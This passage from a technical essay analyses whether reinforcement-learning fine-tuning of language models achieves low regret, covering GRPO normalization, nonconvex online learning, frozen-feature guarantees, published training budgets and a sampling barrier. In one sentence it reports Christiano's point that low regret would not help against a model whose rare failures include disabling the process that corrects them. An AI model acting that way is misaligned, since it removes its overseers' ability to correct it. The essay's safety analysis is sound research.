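The division also increases the effective step size of a KL-penalized update. Correct and incorrect responses now differ in advantage by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of by 1, so an exact step behaves like one with step size $\eta/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In the earlier example, where a correct response had probability 0.01 and $\eta$ was 4, an exact step with a fixed reference raised that probability only to 0.36. With normalized advantages, the effective step size is about 40, and the same step moves almost all the probability to the correct response. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the general formula,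 in which each new pass rate depends on the previous one even with a fixed reference. The larger step size makes a fixed reference less restrictive when the reward is fixed, but it is a problem when rewards change. The Hedge bound needs a small step size, and the effective one is always at least $2\eta$ and has no upper limit.

### Regret against the intended reward

If the model can improve each prompt without affecting the others, the arcsine objective does no harm in the long run. It always increases with $p$, so its maximum is still a pass rate of 1 on every prompt. The objectives can disagree when prompts compete for the same weights. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, and compare policy A with B and policy C with D:

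| Policy | Pass rate, prompt 1 | Pass rate, prompt 2 | Average reward | Average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2.15 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| D | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

If only A and B are available, a learner that maximizes GRPO's objective chooses B and earns 0.1 less per round than it would with A. Its regret on the intended reward reaches 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing linearly, even though the reward never changes. The same learner has zero regret on the arcsine objective. With C and D, it again chooses the policy with the lower reward. If mixtures of A and B are available too, gradient ascent on the arcsine objective can end at either A or B, depending on where it starts, while gradient ascent on expected reward always moves towards A.

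Length normalization also changes the objective. The standard GRPO formula, which Cai and colleagues write out, divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one with 100 tokens gets, and correct short answers gain probability faster than correct long ones. When different prompts push the shared weights in conflicting directions, those with short answers have more influence. A guarantee for this objective would bound regret on a length-weighted reward.

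### Normalization when rewards change

Dividing by the standard deviation partly undoes the factor that makes the plain gradient slow. In the earlier example with two responses, exact normalization widens the gap between their logits by $2\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ per step instead of $2\eta\,p(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is again the learning rate. With initial odds of $o$ against the better response, the time to reach one half is then $(\sqrt o - 1/\sqrt o)/\eta$:

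| Initial probability | Plain gradient | With exact normalization | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $6.6/\eta$ | $2.7/\eta$ | $2.2/\eta$ |
| 0.01 | $54/\eta$ | $9.8/\eta$ | $4.6/\eta$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | $5{,}009/\eta$ | $100/\eta$ | $9.2/\eta$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $500{,}013/\eta$ | $1{,}000/\eta$ | $13.8/\eta$ |

Most of this gain disappears when groups are small. When a response is so rare that almost no group contains it, groups of 16 speed up its recovery by a factor of only $\sqrt{15}$. Recovery from a probability of $10^{-6}$ still takes about $129{,}000/\eta$ steps.

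Even exact normalization doesn't give a no-regret algorithm. The simplest counterexample uses rewards that aren't binary. Suppose response A earns 1 in every third round and 0 in the other two, while response B earns 0.1 in those two rounds and 0 in the third. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward, so every three rounds the learner gets one update toward A and two equally large updates toward B. It settles on B and earns about $0.07T$ over $T$ rounds, while always choosing A would have earned $0.33T$. The plain gradient keeps the reward sizes, so with small steps the learner settles on A.

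When the only rewards are for winning and losing, their sizes no longer matter, but their order still does. In matching pennies with the forfeit option, by the same small-step calculation as before, exact normalization shortens the learner's return to tails from $0.6T$ rounds to $0.42T$. This cuts the regret from $0.4T$ to about $0.05T$, which is still linear. Adding more forfeit options increases the regret. With six instead of one, the learner again fails to return to tails before the game ends, and its regret is back to $0.4T$.

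## What is lost when the policy is a neural network?

Update rules that are no-regret on a table of logits lose that guarantee when the policy is a neural network. Theorems about online learning with nonconvex losses either assume an optimizer that can already find the best network or replace regret with a weaker measure. For a fixed reward, Huang and colleagues prove that several methods learn efficiently, but only in a simplified model with frozen pretrained features.

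### One weight, two kinds of request

A learner with a table of logits can set each logit to whatever value Hedge requires. A network's shared weights can prevent this in three ways. The network may be unable to represent Hedge's target policy. Even if the right weights exist, gradient descent may fail to find them. Finally, an update for one prompt may change the answers to other prompts.

A model with a single trainable weight can show all three. Suppose it receives harmless and harmful requests equally often and earns 1 for complying with a harmless request or refusing a harmful one. The weight $\theta$ makes it more willing to comply with both:

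$$P(\text{comply}\mid\text{harmless}) = \sigma(\theta), \qquad P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{harmful}) = \sigma(4-\theta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

| $\theta$ | Complies with harmless | Refuses harmful | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

If $\theta$ starts at 0 and a training batch happens to contain only harmless requests, a Hedge step with $\eta = 4$ adds 4 to the log-odds of complying with them, which moves $\theta$ to 4. The model now complies with 98% of harmless requests, but it refuses only half of the harmful ones, down from 98%. With a table, it would still refuse 98% of the harmful requests.

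If the batch contains both kinds, Hedge would add 4 to the log-odds of the correct response on each. No value of $\theta$ does this, because the two log-odds always sum to 4. The model does best at $\theta = 2$, so its regret against the best policy of any kind grows by at least 0.12 per round. Its regret against the best value of $\theta$ can still be small. The natural comparator for a neural network is therefore the best policy it can represent, and most of the theory uses that comparator.

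Gradient descent can also miss that policy. Suppose the 4 in the formula is replaced with −4, so that the model is worse at both tasks, and 60% of requests are harmless. Complying with everything earns 0.6 on average, refusing everything earns 0.4, and any compromise earns less than 0.6. If training starts at $\theta = -3$, the gradient points towards refusing, because the model improves fastest in that direction at first. The model ends up refusing everything, and its regret grows by 0.2 per round even though the reward never changes.

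Sharing weights also makes fine-tuning useful, because in a run like R1-Zero's, most questions come up too rarely for a model to learn each one separately.

### Online learning with nonconvex losses

Let $f_t(\theta)$ be the loss in round $t$ of a network with weights $\theta$, for instance its negative expected reward. *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games* (Hazan, Singh and Zhang, 2017) points out that if $f_t$ is the same in every round and the average regret is small, at least one of the weight settings used must have a loss close to the global minimum. Finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is NP-hard in general, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm has low regret on every sequence of nonconvex losses.

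The obstacle is computing time. One could run Hedge with every possible setting of the weights as a separate option. A network with 7 billion weights, each taking one of ten values, has $10^{7\text{ billion}}$ settings. Hedge's regret bound depends on this number only through its logarithm, so it drops below the worst possible regret after about eight billion rounds. But no computer could keep track of that many settings.

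Theorists often get around this by assuming an optimization oracle, a procedure that finds the best weights for any loss it receives. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, use one to run follow the perturbed leader, which chooses the weights with the lowest total past loss after adding some random noise:

$$\theta_t \approx \arg\min_\theta\; \sum_{s<t} f_s(\theta) - \xi_t\cdot\theta$$

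Here $\xi_t$ is a random vector. They allow the oracle to miss the minimum by $\alpha + \beta\,\|\xi_t\|_1$. If the losses don't change too sharply with the weights and there are $d$ weights, the average regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d^{3/2}}{\sqrt T} + \alpha + \beta\, d^{3/2}\sqrt T$$

This has the best possible dependence on $T$ if $\alpha$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ and $\beta$ like $1/T$. *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (2018) had earlier given the slower rate $T^{-1/3}$. Running two such learners against each other approximates an equilibrium even when the game is nonconvex for both, which debate would need.

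The theorem is hard to use for language models. With 7 billion weights and all other constants set to 1, the first term falls below 1 only after about $3\times10^{29}$ rounds. The oracle must also be accurate to one part in a million of the total loss, which can reach 10,000 after 10,000 rounds, because $\alpha$ must be at most 0.01 to add no more than 0.01 to the average regret.

More fundamentally, the oracle has to find the best network for the sum of all past rewards, which is a fixed-reward problem. The theorem therefore reduces the problem of changing rewards to a slightly noisy version of the fixed-reward problem, and the example of coverage collapse shows that the plain gradient can take exponentially long to solve a fixed-reward problem. Ordinary fine-tuning also doesn't follow this procedure, since it takes a step on the latest rewards instead of optimizing again for all of them.

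The noise is essential because, as Suggala and Netrapalli show, no deterministic algorithm is no-regret on arbitrary nonconvex losses. Suppose there is one weight between 0 and 1, and an adversary can compute the learner's next choice. The adversary picks a loss that is 1 at that point, falls linearly to 0 at a distance of 0.1, and stays at 0 beyond that. The learner loses 1 in every round. A fixed weight chosen uniformly at random loses at most 0.1 per round on average, so at least one fixed weight loses at most $0.1T$ in total, and regret is at least $0.9T$.

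A deterministic training rule for policies can still be no-regret. Hedge computes its probabilities deterministically, and it is no-regret because expected reward is linear in those probabilities and a table can represent every mixture of responses. This guarantee is lost if the network can't represent the mixtures it needs. In matching pennies, a network that could only play pure heads or pure tails would lose every round to an opponent who could predict its weights, while the better of always playing heads and always playing tails would at least break even.

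### Very wide networks

If a network is wide enough, its weights need to change only slightly during training. Its output is then almost linear in the weights, and the regret proof for convex losses nearly applies.

*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (2021) uses this fact to prove a regret bound for projected online gradient descent. The comparators are networks whose weights lie within a small distance of the initial ones, and that distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) gives a bound on average regret of order

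$$L D\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{T}} + \frac{L^2D^{3/2}}{m^{1/4}}$$

where $m$ is the width, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, $D$ measures the range of the weights and $L$ limits how steep the loss is. The second term is the price of treating the network as linear. It does not shrink with more rounds, and halving it takes a network 16 times as wide. For any fixed width, the bound on total regret is linear in $T$.

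The second bound also requires the loss to be convex in the network's output. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting text, is convex in the logits. Expected reward is not concave in the logits, so the bound does not cover the plain policy gradient. It could apply to methods such as REBEL that fit log-ratios to rewards by squared error. But low regret on the squared error only means the fit is good on average over the responses used for fitting, which does not directly bound regret on the reward.

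### Local regret

Another approach is to give up on finding the best network. Hazan and colleagues define local regret, which asks only that the learner end up where the gradient is small. For weights without constraints, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\nabla F_{t,w}(\theta_t)\big\|^2, \qquad F_{t,w}(\theta) = \frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} f_{t-i}(\theta)$$

The function $F_{t,w}$ averages the last $w$ losses. Without this averaging, an adversary could flip a coin in each round to decide whether the loss slopes up or down, and every learner would face a large gradient.

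The algorithm takes gradient steps on the averaged loss after each round until the gradient's length is below $\delta/w$, where $\delta$ is now a tolerance. If the gradient of each loss has length at most $L$, local regret is at most $(\delta+2L)^2\,T/w^2$, and the total number of steps is of order $Tw$. For example, with $\delta = L = 1$, a window of $w = 100$ rounds and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, local regret is at most 9. No algorithm can improve on the order $T/w^2$ in the worst case.

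A learner can have low local regret and still have high regret. In matching pennies with the forfeit option, the plain gradient has regret of about $0.4T$. While the opponent keeps showing the same side, each small step with learning rate $\eta$ raises expected reward by about $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient. Expected reward can rise by at most 2 before the opponent switches sides and 2 after, so with $w = 1$ the local regret is at most about $4/\eta$, however long the game lasts. After the switch the learner loses almost every round, but the gradient is tiny because tails has become so improbable.

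The same choice arises in later work on games against opponents who adapt to the learner. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) either assumes a nonconvex oracle, which may be intractable, or minimizes a local version of its regret measure.

### Games with too many options to list

Even a perfect oracle may not be enough. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, consider a learner with $N$ options and an oracle that instantly finds the best option against any mixture of the adversary's actions. They measure the total computing time needed to bring average regret down to a small constant. Up to logarithmic factors, it is as follows, along with its value for $N = 2^{1000}$, the size suggested for debate:

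| Setting | Order of the time needed | For $N = 2^{1000}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Changing rewards, no oracle | $N$ | $10^{301}$ |
| Changing rewards, with the oracle | $\sqrt N$ | $3\times10^{150}$ |
| Fixed distribution, with the oracle | $\log N$ | about 700 |

The two versions of the title question differ greatly in difficulty, because an optimizer that makes learning easy when rewards come from a fixed distribution can be nearly useless when an adversary chooses them. The same lower bound of order $\sqrt N$ holds for approximating the value of a zero-sum game when both players have best-response oracles.

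A learner that just plays the best response to the past can do badly. In one example, option A earns 0.5 in the first round and B earns nothing. After that, B earns 1 in even rounds and A earns 1 in odd rounds. The option with the higher total always earns 0 in the next round, so the learner earns nothing from the second round on, while A and B each earn about $T/2$. Hazan and Koren's lower bound covers every strategy that randomizes instead, for example by querying the oracle on random subsets of past rounds.

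In their analysis of debate, Chen and colleagues therefore assume a smooth oracle, which adds independent random noise to each option's total past reward and returns the one with the highest noisy total. In the example, A's and B's totals never differ by more than 0.5. If the noise is much larger than that, the learner plays each about half the time and earns about $T/2$ too.

Follow the perturbed leader with this oracle has regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$. The typical size of the noise is $\sqrt{T/\log N}$, or about 3.8 for 10,000 rounds and $2^{1000}$ sentences. The noise has the same effect as Hedge's small step size, because it makes the choice probabilities change only gradually with the totals. When the noise has a Gumbel distribution, the option with the highest noisy total is exactly a draw from Hedge's policy.

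The lower bound applies to oracles that can only optimize against actions the adversary might take, so it doesn't cover the smooth oracle. The oracle in Suggala and Netrapalli's theorem is also stronger than those oracles, because it accepts a random linear term. Hazan and Koren show that without this ability, the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of weights.

A language model would be a smooth oracle if its logits for complete responses equalled their scaled total past rewards, because sampling from a softmax is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the logits and taking the largest. But such a model would already be playing Hedge's policy, and whether training can produce it is the original problem.

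Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that controls internal regret, the most a player could have gained by replacing every use of one option with some other option. Its running time is polynomial in $T$ and does not grow in proportion to $N$. In a talk on this work, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) said the algorithm was not yet practical and suggested adding noise to the judge's probabilities or the debaters' logits. Chen and colleagues later reported experiments in which adding noise improved debates in some settings.

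### How much error the update tolerates

A network doesn't need to match Hedge exactly. To see how much error is acceptable when rewards change, let $q_{t+1}$ be Hedge's target, computed from the current policy $\pi_t$, and let $\pi_{t+1}$ be the policy that training actually produces. Repeating the proof of the Hedge bound with this distinction gives one extra term:

$$R_T \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_1)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} + \frac1\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t, \qquad e_t = \sum_y \pi^\star(y)\,\log\frac{q_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{t+1}(y)}$$

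The error $e_t$ measures how far the network falls short of the target on the comparator's responses. It can be negative, so random errors largely cancel, but a consistent bias adds up. If every $e_t$ equals $e$, the bound on average regret rises by $e/\eta$. In the earlier example with 10,000 rounds, the best $\eta$ was 0.06, so keeping the increase below 0.01 requires $e$ to be below 0.0006. The network's probabilities for the comparator's responses may then fall short of their targets by only 0.06% per round.

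Interference between prompts adds to the same error term. Training on the batch of harmless requests cut the refusal rate on harmful ones from 0.98 to 0.50, an error of $\log(0.98/0.50) \approx 0.67$.

$e_t$ is hard to measure during training, because the responses are sampled from the model and not from the comparator. Suppose a response has probability $10^{-6}$ under Hedge's target and $10^{-9}$ under the network. The KL divergence of the network's policy from the target is only about $10^{-6}$. But if the comparator always gives that response, $e_t$ is 6.9, and this round adds 115 to the regret bound.

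For a fixed reward, Huang and colleagues give an explicit tolerance. Let the base model have coverage $\mathcal C$ and suppose that in each of $T$ rounds

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,q_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{64\,\mathcal C\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

Then the final policy satisfies

$$J^\star - J(\pi_{\text{final}}) \le \frac{\log(2\mathcal C)}{\eta T}$$

This is nearly the rate of exact Hedge. The policies also keep most of the base model's coverage. For at least a fraction $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{\log(eT)})$ of prompts, every policy in the run gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model does.

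With $\mathcal C = 51$ and $\eta = 1$, reaching a shortfall of 0.05 takes 93 rounds, and the KL error in each round must be below $6.4\times10^{-9}$. The coverage guarantee then applies to at least 79% of prompts.

A rough calculation shows why the tolerance is so strict. Suppose the optimal responses to a prompt have a small probability $p$. Reducing $p$ by a fraction $\delta$ produces a KL divergence of only about $p\,\delta^2/2$. If $p$ is not to halve over $T$ rounds, each round can reduce it by a fraction of at most about $0.7/T$, so the tolerance has to be around $p/(4T^2)$. Since $1/p$ is the coverage on that prompt, this has the same form as the theorem's condition, apart from the logarithm and the constant.

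The theorem holds for any kind of policy, including a neural network. What remains is to show that training meets the tolerance.

### Guarantees for frozen features

Huang and colleagues show this for softmax linear policies. Each pair of prompt and response has a fixed list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$, and training adjusts only the weights on these features. The reward must be linear in the same features:

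$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \exp\big(\phi(x,y)\cdot\theta\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \phi(x,y)\cdot\theta_\star$$

Under these assumptions, Hedge's target is the policy with weights $\theta_t + \eta\,\theta_\star$, so the model can always represent it. Sharing weights also does no harm, because the same change to the weights is correct for every prompt. The model with one weight for compliance violates these assumptions, since its only feature is whether it complies, and complying is right for one kind of request and wrong for the other.

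The remaining difficulty is finding the target by gradient steps on sampled responses. Huang and colleagues bound the cost of reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Up to constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Method | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping, reference reset each round | $\mathcal C B^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $\mathcal C B^3\,(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^3$ |
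| Kimi loss with the mean reward | $\mathcal C^{5/4}B^{7/2}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ | $\mathcal C^{5/4}B^{7/2}\,(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ |
| REBEL with both responses from the current policy | $\mathcal C B^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $\mathcal C B^3/\varepsilon^3$ |

The number $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector times the length of $\theta_\star$. All these requirements are polynomial, whereas the plain gradient with a fixed reference can take exponentially many steps.

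In the theorem, the number of rounds grows like $1/\varepsilon$ and the tolerance shrinks like $\varepsilon^2/\mathcal C$. The number of gradient steps per round grows like one over the tolerance, so the total number of steps grows like $1/\varepsilon^3$, which is the cube in the first row. The Kimi method's step count grows faster because of the bias from the mean reward. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies its steps by about 11, compared with 8 for the other two. However, its loss is convex in $\theta$ when the features are frozen, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

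PPO's objective is not concave even with frozen features, but a strong penalty keeps it manageable by limiting how much probabilities can increase. With $\eta = 1/B$, no probability in the inner loop exceeds $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$ times its value under the reference policy, and no target probability exceeds $e^4 \approx 55$ times the current one. These limits do not depend on $\varepsilon$ or the base model, as the proof requires, but constants this large can make the bounds loose.

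The assumptions are far from real fine-tuning in several respects:

- **Frozen features.** Developers usually update weights throughout the network, which changes the features. Even freezing everything except the last layer would not quite satisfy the assumption, because a language model normalizes its probabilities after every token and not once per response.
- **Linear reward.** One can make any reward linear by giving each pair of prompt and response a feature of its own, but this brings back the table. If all rewards are 0 or 1, $B$ is then the square root of the number of correct pairs, which is astronomical for text.
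- **Fixed reward.** The vector $\theta_\star$ must be the same in every round.

The last assumption matters most for adversarial regret. If the reward changes but stays linear in the features, the model can still represent every Hedge target, and exact updates are still no-regret. But with sampled responses, the coverage guarantee applies only to responses that are optimal under the fixed reward. When $\eta = 1$, if a response earns 0 for 100 rounds while its competitors earn 1, its probability relative to theirs falls by a factor of $e^{100}$. If it then becomes the best response, the learner will practically never sample it.

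Huang and colleagues acknowledge that richer networks may bring problems their framework doesn't cover, but they expect the main lesson about moving the reference to carry over.

### Approximation error in the natural policy gradient

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* allows for a network that cannot represent the ideal update. It analyses the natural policy gradient, which fits a linear function to the advantages in each round. Leaving out constants, and assuming two actions for simplicity, the shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most

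$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + D_\infty\,\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}$$

- $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the extra squared error that comes from fitting to a finite sample.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the squared error of the best possible fit.
- $\kappa$ is a condition number, which is large if the training data barely vary along some direction that matters to the best policy.
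- $D_\infty$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy meets a situation and how often training does.
- $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective number of successive decisions.

More samples reduce $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size. The bound takes the square root of $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$, so halving its contribution takes 16 times as many samples. More rounds reduce only the last term, which shrinks at the same rate as Hedge's average adversarial regret.

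The approximation error does not shrink, even with unlimited samples and rounds. In a one-step problem with $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}} = 0.0001$, if some kind of prompt is 100 times as common in use as it was in training, the bound still allows a shortfall of 0.1, so it permits regret that grows linearly. If each token counts as a decision, the situations are partial texts, and $D_\infty$ can be enormous because the best policy may always begin a certain proof with a step that almost never appears in training.

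When the features can represent the values of all policies exactly, $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is zero. A suitable starting distribution then keeps $\kappa$ polynomial in the number of features, and the total work required is polynomial too. As in Huang and colleagues' analysis, good guarantees depend on features that already fit the reward.

### Does SGD have low regret in practice?

Christiano was more optimistic in a 2018 exchange with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that a trained network would make strange errors on inputs unlike its training data. Christiano replied that developers could retrain on the new inputs, and that all evidence so far was consistent with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on random batches of data) having a regret bound in practice. He did not claim that the evidence established such a bound, and he cited no measurements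 of regret. He also acknowledged that low regret would not help against a model whose rare failures include disabling the process that corrects them.

As in Christiano's retraining argument, the comparator is whatever policy the network could have learned, and there is no explicit list of competing policies. Hedge's regret bound doesn't require knowing how many policies there are, because it depends on the comparator's divergence from the starting policy rather than on their number.

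The success of deep learning gives the claim some support. Suggala and Netrapalli justify their oracle because SGD seems to find near-optimal weights reasonably fast, even for deep networks. If SGD also does this for the sum of all past losses, then retraining on everything seen so far, with some added noise, would have low regret.

However, most of this experience comes from supervised learning, where the training data contain the right answer. If the model gives the right answer probability $p$, the cross-entropy gradient raises its logit in proportion to $1-p$, while the gradient of expected reward raises it in proportion to $p(1-p)$. At $p = 10^{-6}$, the first factor is almost 1 and the second is about one in a million. So when a model is confidently wrong, supervised learning corrects it quickly, while policy gradient hardly changes it. Razin and colleagues found a similar contrast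 in real language models when they compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning.

Policy-gradient methods are not no-regret in general. The plain gradient has linear regret in matching pennies with the forfeit option when the policy is a table of logits, which is a very simple network. Policy-gradient fine-tuning could still be no-regret for large pretrained networks on the reward changes that occur in practice, because transfer between prompts might restore responses that have become rare.

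Experiments could refute the claim that fine-tuning is no-regret more easily than confirm it. One could fine-tune a model on a sequence of changing rewards, train a second model from the same start on the sum of those rewards, and compare the total reward each earns over the sequence. If the second model earned far more, the first would have high regret. If it did not, there might still be a much better policy that neither run had found.

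## Is a real training run long enough for a bound to say anything?

Published reinforcement learning runs are long enough for the ideal Hedge bound to be informative if the base model already gives good responses now and then. Most would be far too short if they started from a model that produced uniformly random text. But the bound assumes exact updates and a score for every possible response, and real runs have neither. Experiments also suggest that training can lose good responses, because a base model given enough samples per problem can solve more problems than the model trained from it.

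### Rounds for an ideal learner

With the best step size, Hedge's average regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{D/(2T)}$, where $D$ is the comparator's divergence from the starting policy. If the learner starts uniform over $N$ possible responses and the comparator always gives one of them, $D$ is $\log N$. Bringing the bound down to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes $D/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds:

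| Starting policy | $D$ | Rounds for 0.1 | Rounds for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over texts of 1,000 tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 11,513 | 576,000 | 58 million |
| Base model that gives an optimal response with probability 0.001 | 6.9 | 345 | 34,500 |

The base model makes such a difference because $D$ is the logarithm of how unlikely the comparator's responses were at the start. For a target of 0.1, each tenfold drop in their initial probability adds 115 rounds. A uniform policy gives any particular text a probability of $10^{-5000}$, while the base model in the table gives the comparator's responses a probability of $10^{-3}$.

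These counts hold no matter how the rewards change. If the reward stays fixed, the learner can take larger steps, and with $\eta = 1$ the base model in the table gets within 0.1 of the optimum after 70 exact rounds.

Both rows of the table are optimistic for real training. In each round, the ideal learner sees the score of every response to every prompt, whereas a real learner needs about 1,000 draws to see a response with probability 0.001 even once. The ideal learner also solves each round's KL-penalized problem exactly. Developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, as Huang and colleagues note, and often leave out the penalty. Even with full feedback, the plain gradient would need more rounds because it raises the probability of rare responses so slowly.

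A few hopeless prompts can also dominate $D$, which is an average over prompts. If the base model is no better than uniform on 1% of prompts, $D$ rises from 6.9 to 122, and the learner needs 6,100 rounds instead of 345. Choosing a comparator that copies the base model on those prompts brings the count back to about 345, but the bound then no longer shows that the learner does well on them.

### Published training budgets

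Reports of training runs count "steps", but the meaning of a step varies. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains a model to use tools, each step draws 1,280 responses and makes 80 gradient updates on them, so 500 steps contain 40,000 updates. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), which trains models with 8 and 14 billion parameters for up to about 700 steps, uses each batch of prompts for one update. The best count for comparing regret across runs is the number of generation batches.

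Some recent runs are short. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a model trained with only 200 reinforcement learning steps after supervised fine-tuning. Others are much longer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps with a recipe they call ScaleRL. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained for 3,000 steps with ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a 20,000-step run on a small model.

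The last column shows what the Hedge bound would be for each run if the learner were ideal and its base model produced an optimal response with probability 0.001. Each step counts as one generation batch, except in R1-Zero, where each batch covers 16 updates.

| Run | Generation batches | Prompts × responses per batch | Ideal bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad model | 200 | 128 × 8 | 0.13 |
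| Tool-using model | 500 | 256 × 5 | 0.08 |
| R1-Zero | 650 | 512 × 16 | 0.07 |
| General-domain models | up to 700 | 128 × 16 | 0.07 |
| ProRL | 3,000 | 16 responses per prompt | 0.03 |
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 7,400 | 48 × 16 by default | 0.02 |
| Small model | 20,000 | 32 × 128 | 0.01 |

From a uniform start, the bound would be below 1 only for the last two runs, at 0.88 and 0.54. So for a model with a good base, the main obstacle is that none of these runs performs exact Hedge updates, not the number of rounds.

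A real run visits each prompt far fewer times than it has rounds. The tool-using model trained on each of its 128,000 prompts once. With the default batch size, 7,400 steps of ScaleRL would pass over its roughly 52,000 training prompts about seven times. An ideal learner updates its policy on every prompt in each of its 345 rounds, whereas real runs rely on transfer between prompts, which the Hedge bound does not guarantee.

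The number of rounds can't be calculated from some reports. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists its training prompts by dataset, including 3,000 mathematics prompts from Open-Reasoner-Zero for its reasoning model, but a prompt can appear in more than one batch. Its developers, like DAPO's, also replace groups of responses that provide no training signal, so they draw more responses than they use for training.

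The set of possible responses can also change during a run. R1-Zero's developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 of its 10,400 updates, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports a jump in performance at that point. A comparator that writes responses longer than 32,768 tokens was not available for most of the run, so a single bound over all 10,400 updates would have to exclude it.

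### Learning within the base model's reach

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu give a more realistic guarantee for sampled responses. Their model applies a softmax to frozen features, one token at a time. Each prompt has one correct response of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$. They assume that some fixed setting of the weights, scaled to length 1, scores each correct next token higher than any other token by at least $\gamma$, called the margin.

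The algorithm draws a response $y$ from a sampling policy, scores it, and makes the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_t\, r(x,y)\,\nabla\log p_{w_t}(y\mid x)$$

where $w_t$ are the weights and $p_{w_t}$ is the model's policy. If the model itself does the sampling, this is REINFORCE. But the sampling policy can instead be a mixture that includes the base model. The expected update is then weighted by a response's probability under that mixture, which doesn't shrink when the current model makes the response rare. This avoids the factor that slows the plain gradient. With rewards of 0 or 1, the algorithm is simply supervised learning on the correct responses it finds, which has a convex loss.

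Suppose the base model gives the correct response with probability at least $\alpha$. Up to constants and logarithms, a version that draws repeatedly until it finds a correct response reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ on such prompts after

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha + \frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

scored responses. With $\alpha = 0.001$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.1, this is about 100,000. R1-Zero's training scored 5.3 million. The comparison is only rough, because nobody knows the margin of a real language model and halving it quadruples the number.

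The olympiad model's training used a related idea. Its developers saved responses to problems that the model solved less than 25% of the time and trained on them again until its success rate reached 50%. A rare success could then influence several updates without the model having to generate it again.

### The barrier beyond it

The picture changes for prompts on which the base model is hopeless. To bring the error over all prompts below $\varepsilon$, the learner must succeed on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. What matters is therefore how likely the correct response is on the hardest prompts that it can't afford to skip. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this number the likelihood quantile:

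$$Q(\varepsilon) = \sup\big\{\alpha : \Pr_x\big(\pi_1(y^\star_x\mid x)\le\alpha\big)\le\varepsilon\big\}$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the base model and $y^\star_x$ is the correct response to prompt $x$. Replacing $1/\alpha$ with $1/Q(\varepsilon)$ in the earlier formula gives the number of scored responses needed.

Suppose the base model gives the correct response 1% of the time on 90% of prompts and does no better than uniform guessing on the other 10%. With a margin of 0.1, reaching an error of 20% takes about 10,500 scored responses. Reaching an error of 5% requires progress on that last 10%, which takes more than $10^{5000}$ scored responses when responses are 1,000 tokens long.

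Changing the algorithm doesn't remove this barrier, because on some problems of this kind every learner that sees only a score for the complete response provably needs nearly as many. Better supervised pretraining doesn't remove it in the worst case either. With too few labelled examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the base model may be no better than guessing uniformly on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. With clearly more examples than that, it already has an error of about $\varepsilon$, which leaves reinforcement learning little to improve. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular language model faces the barrier.

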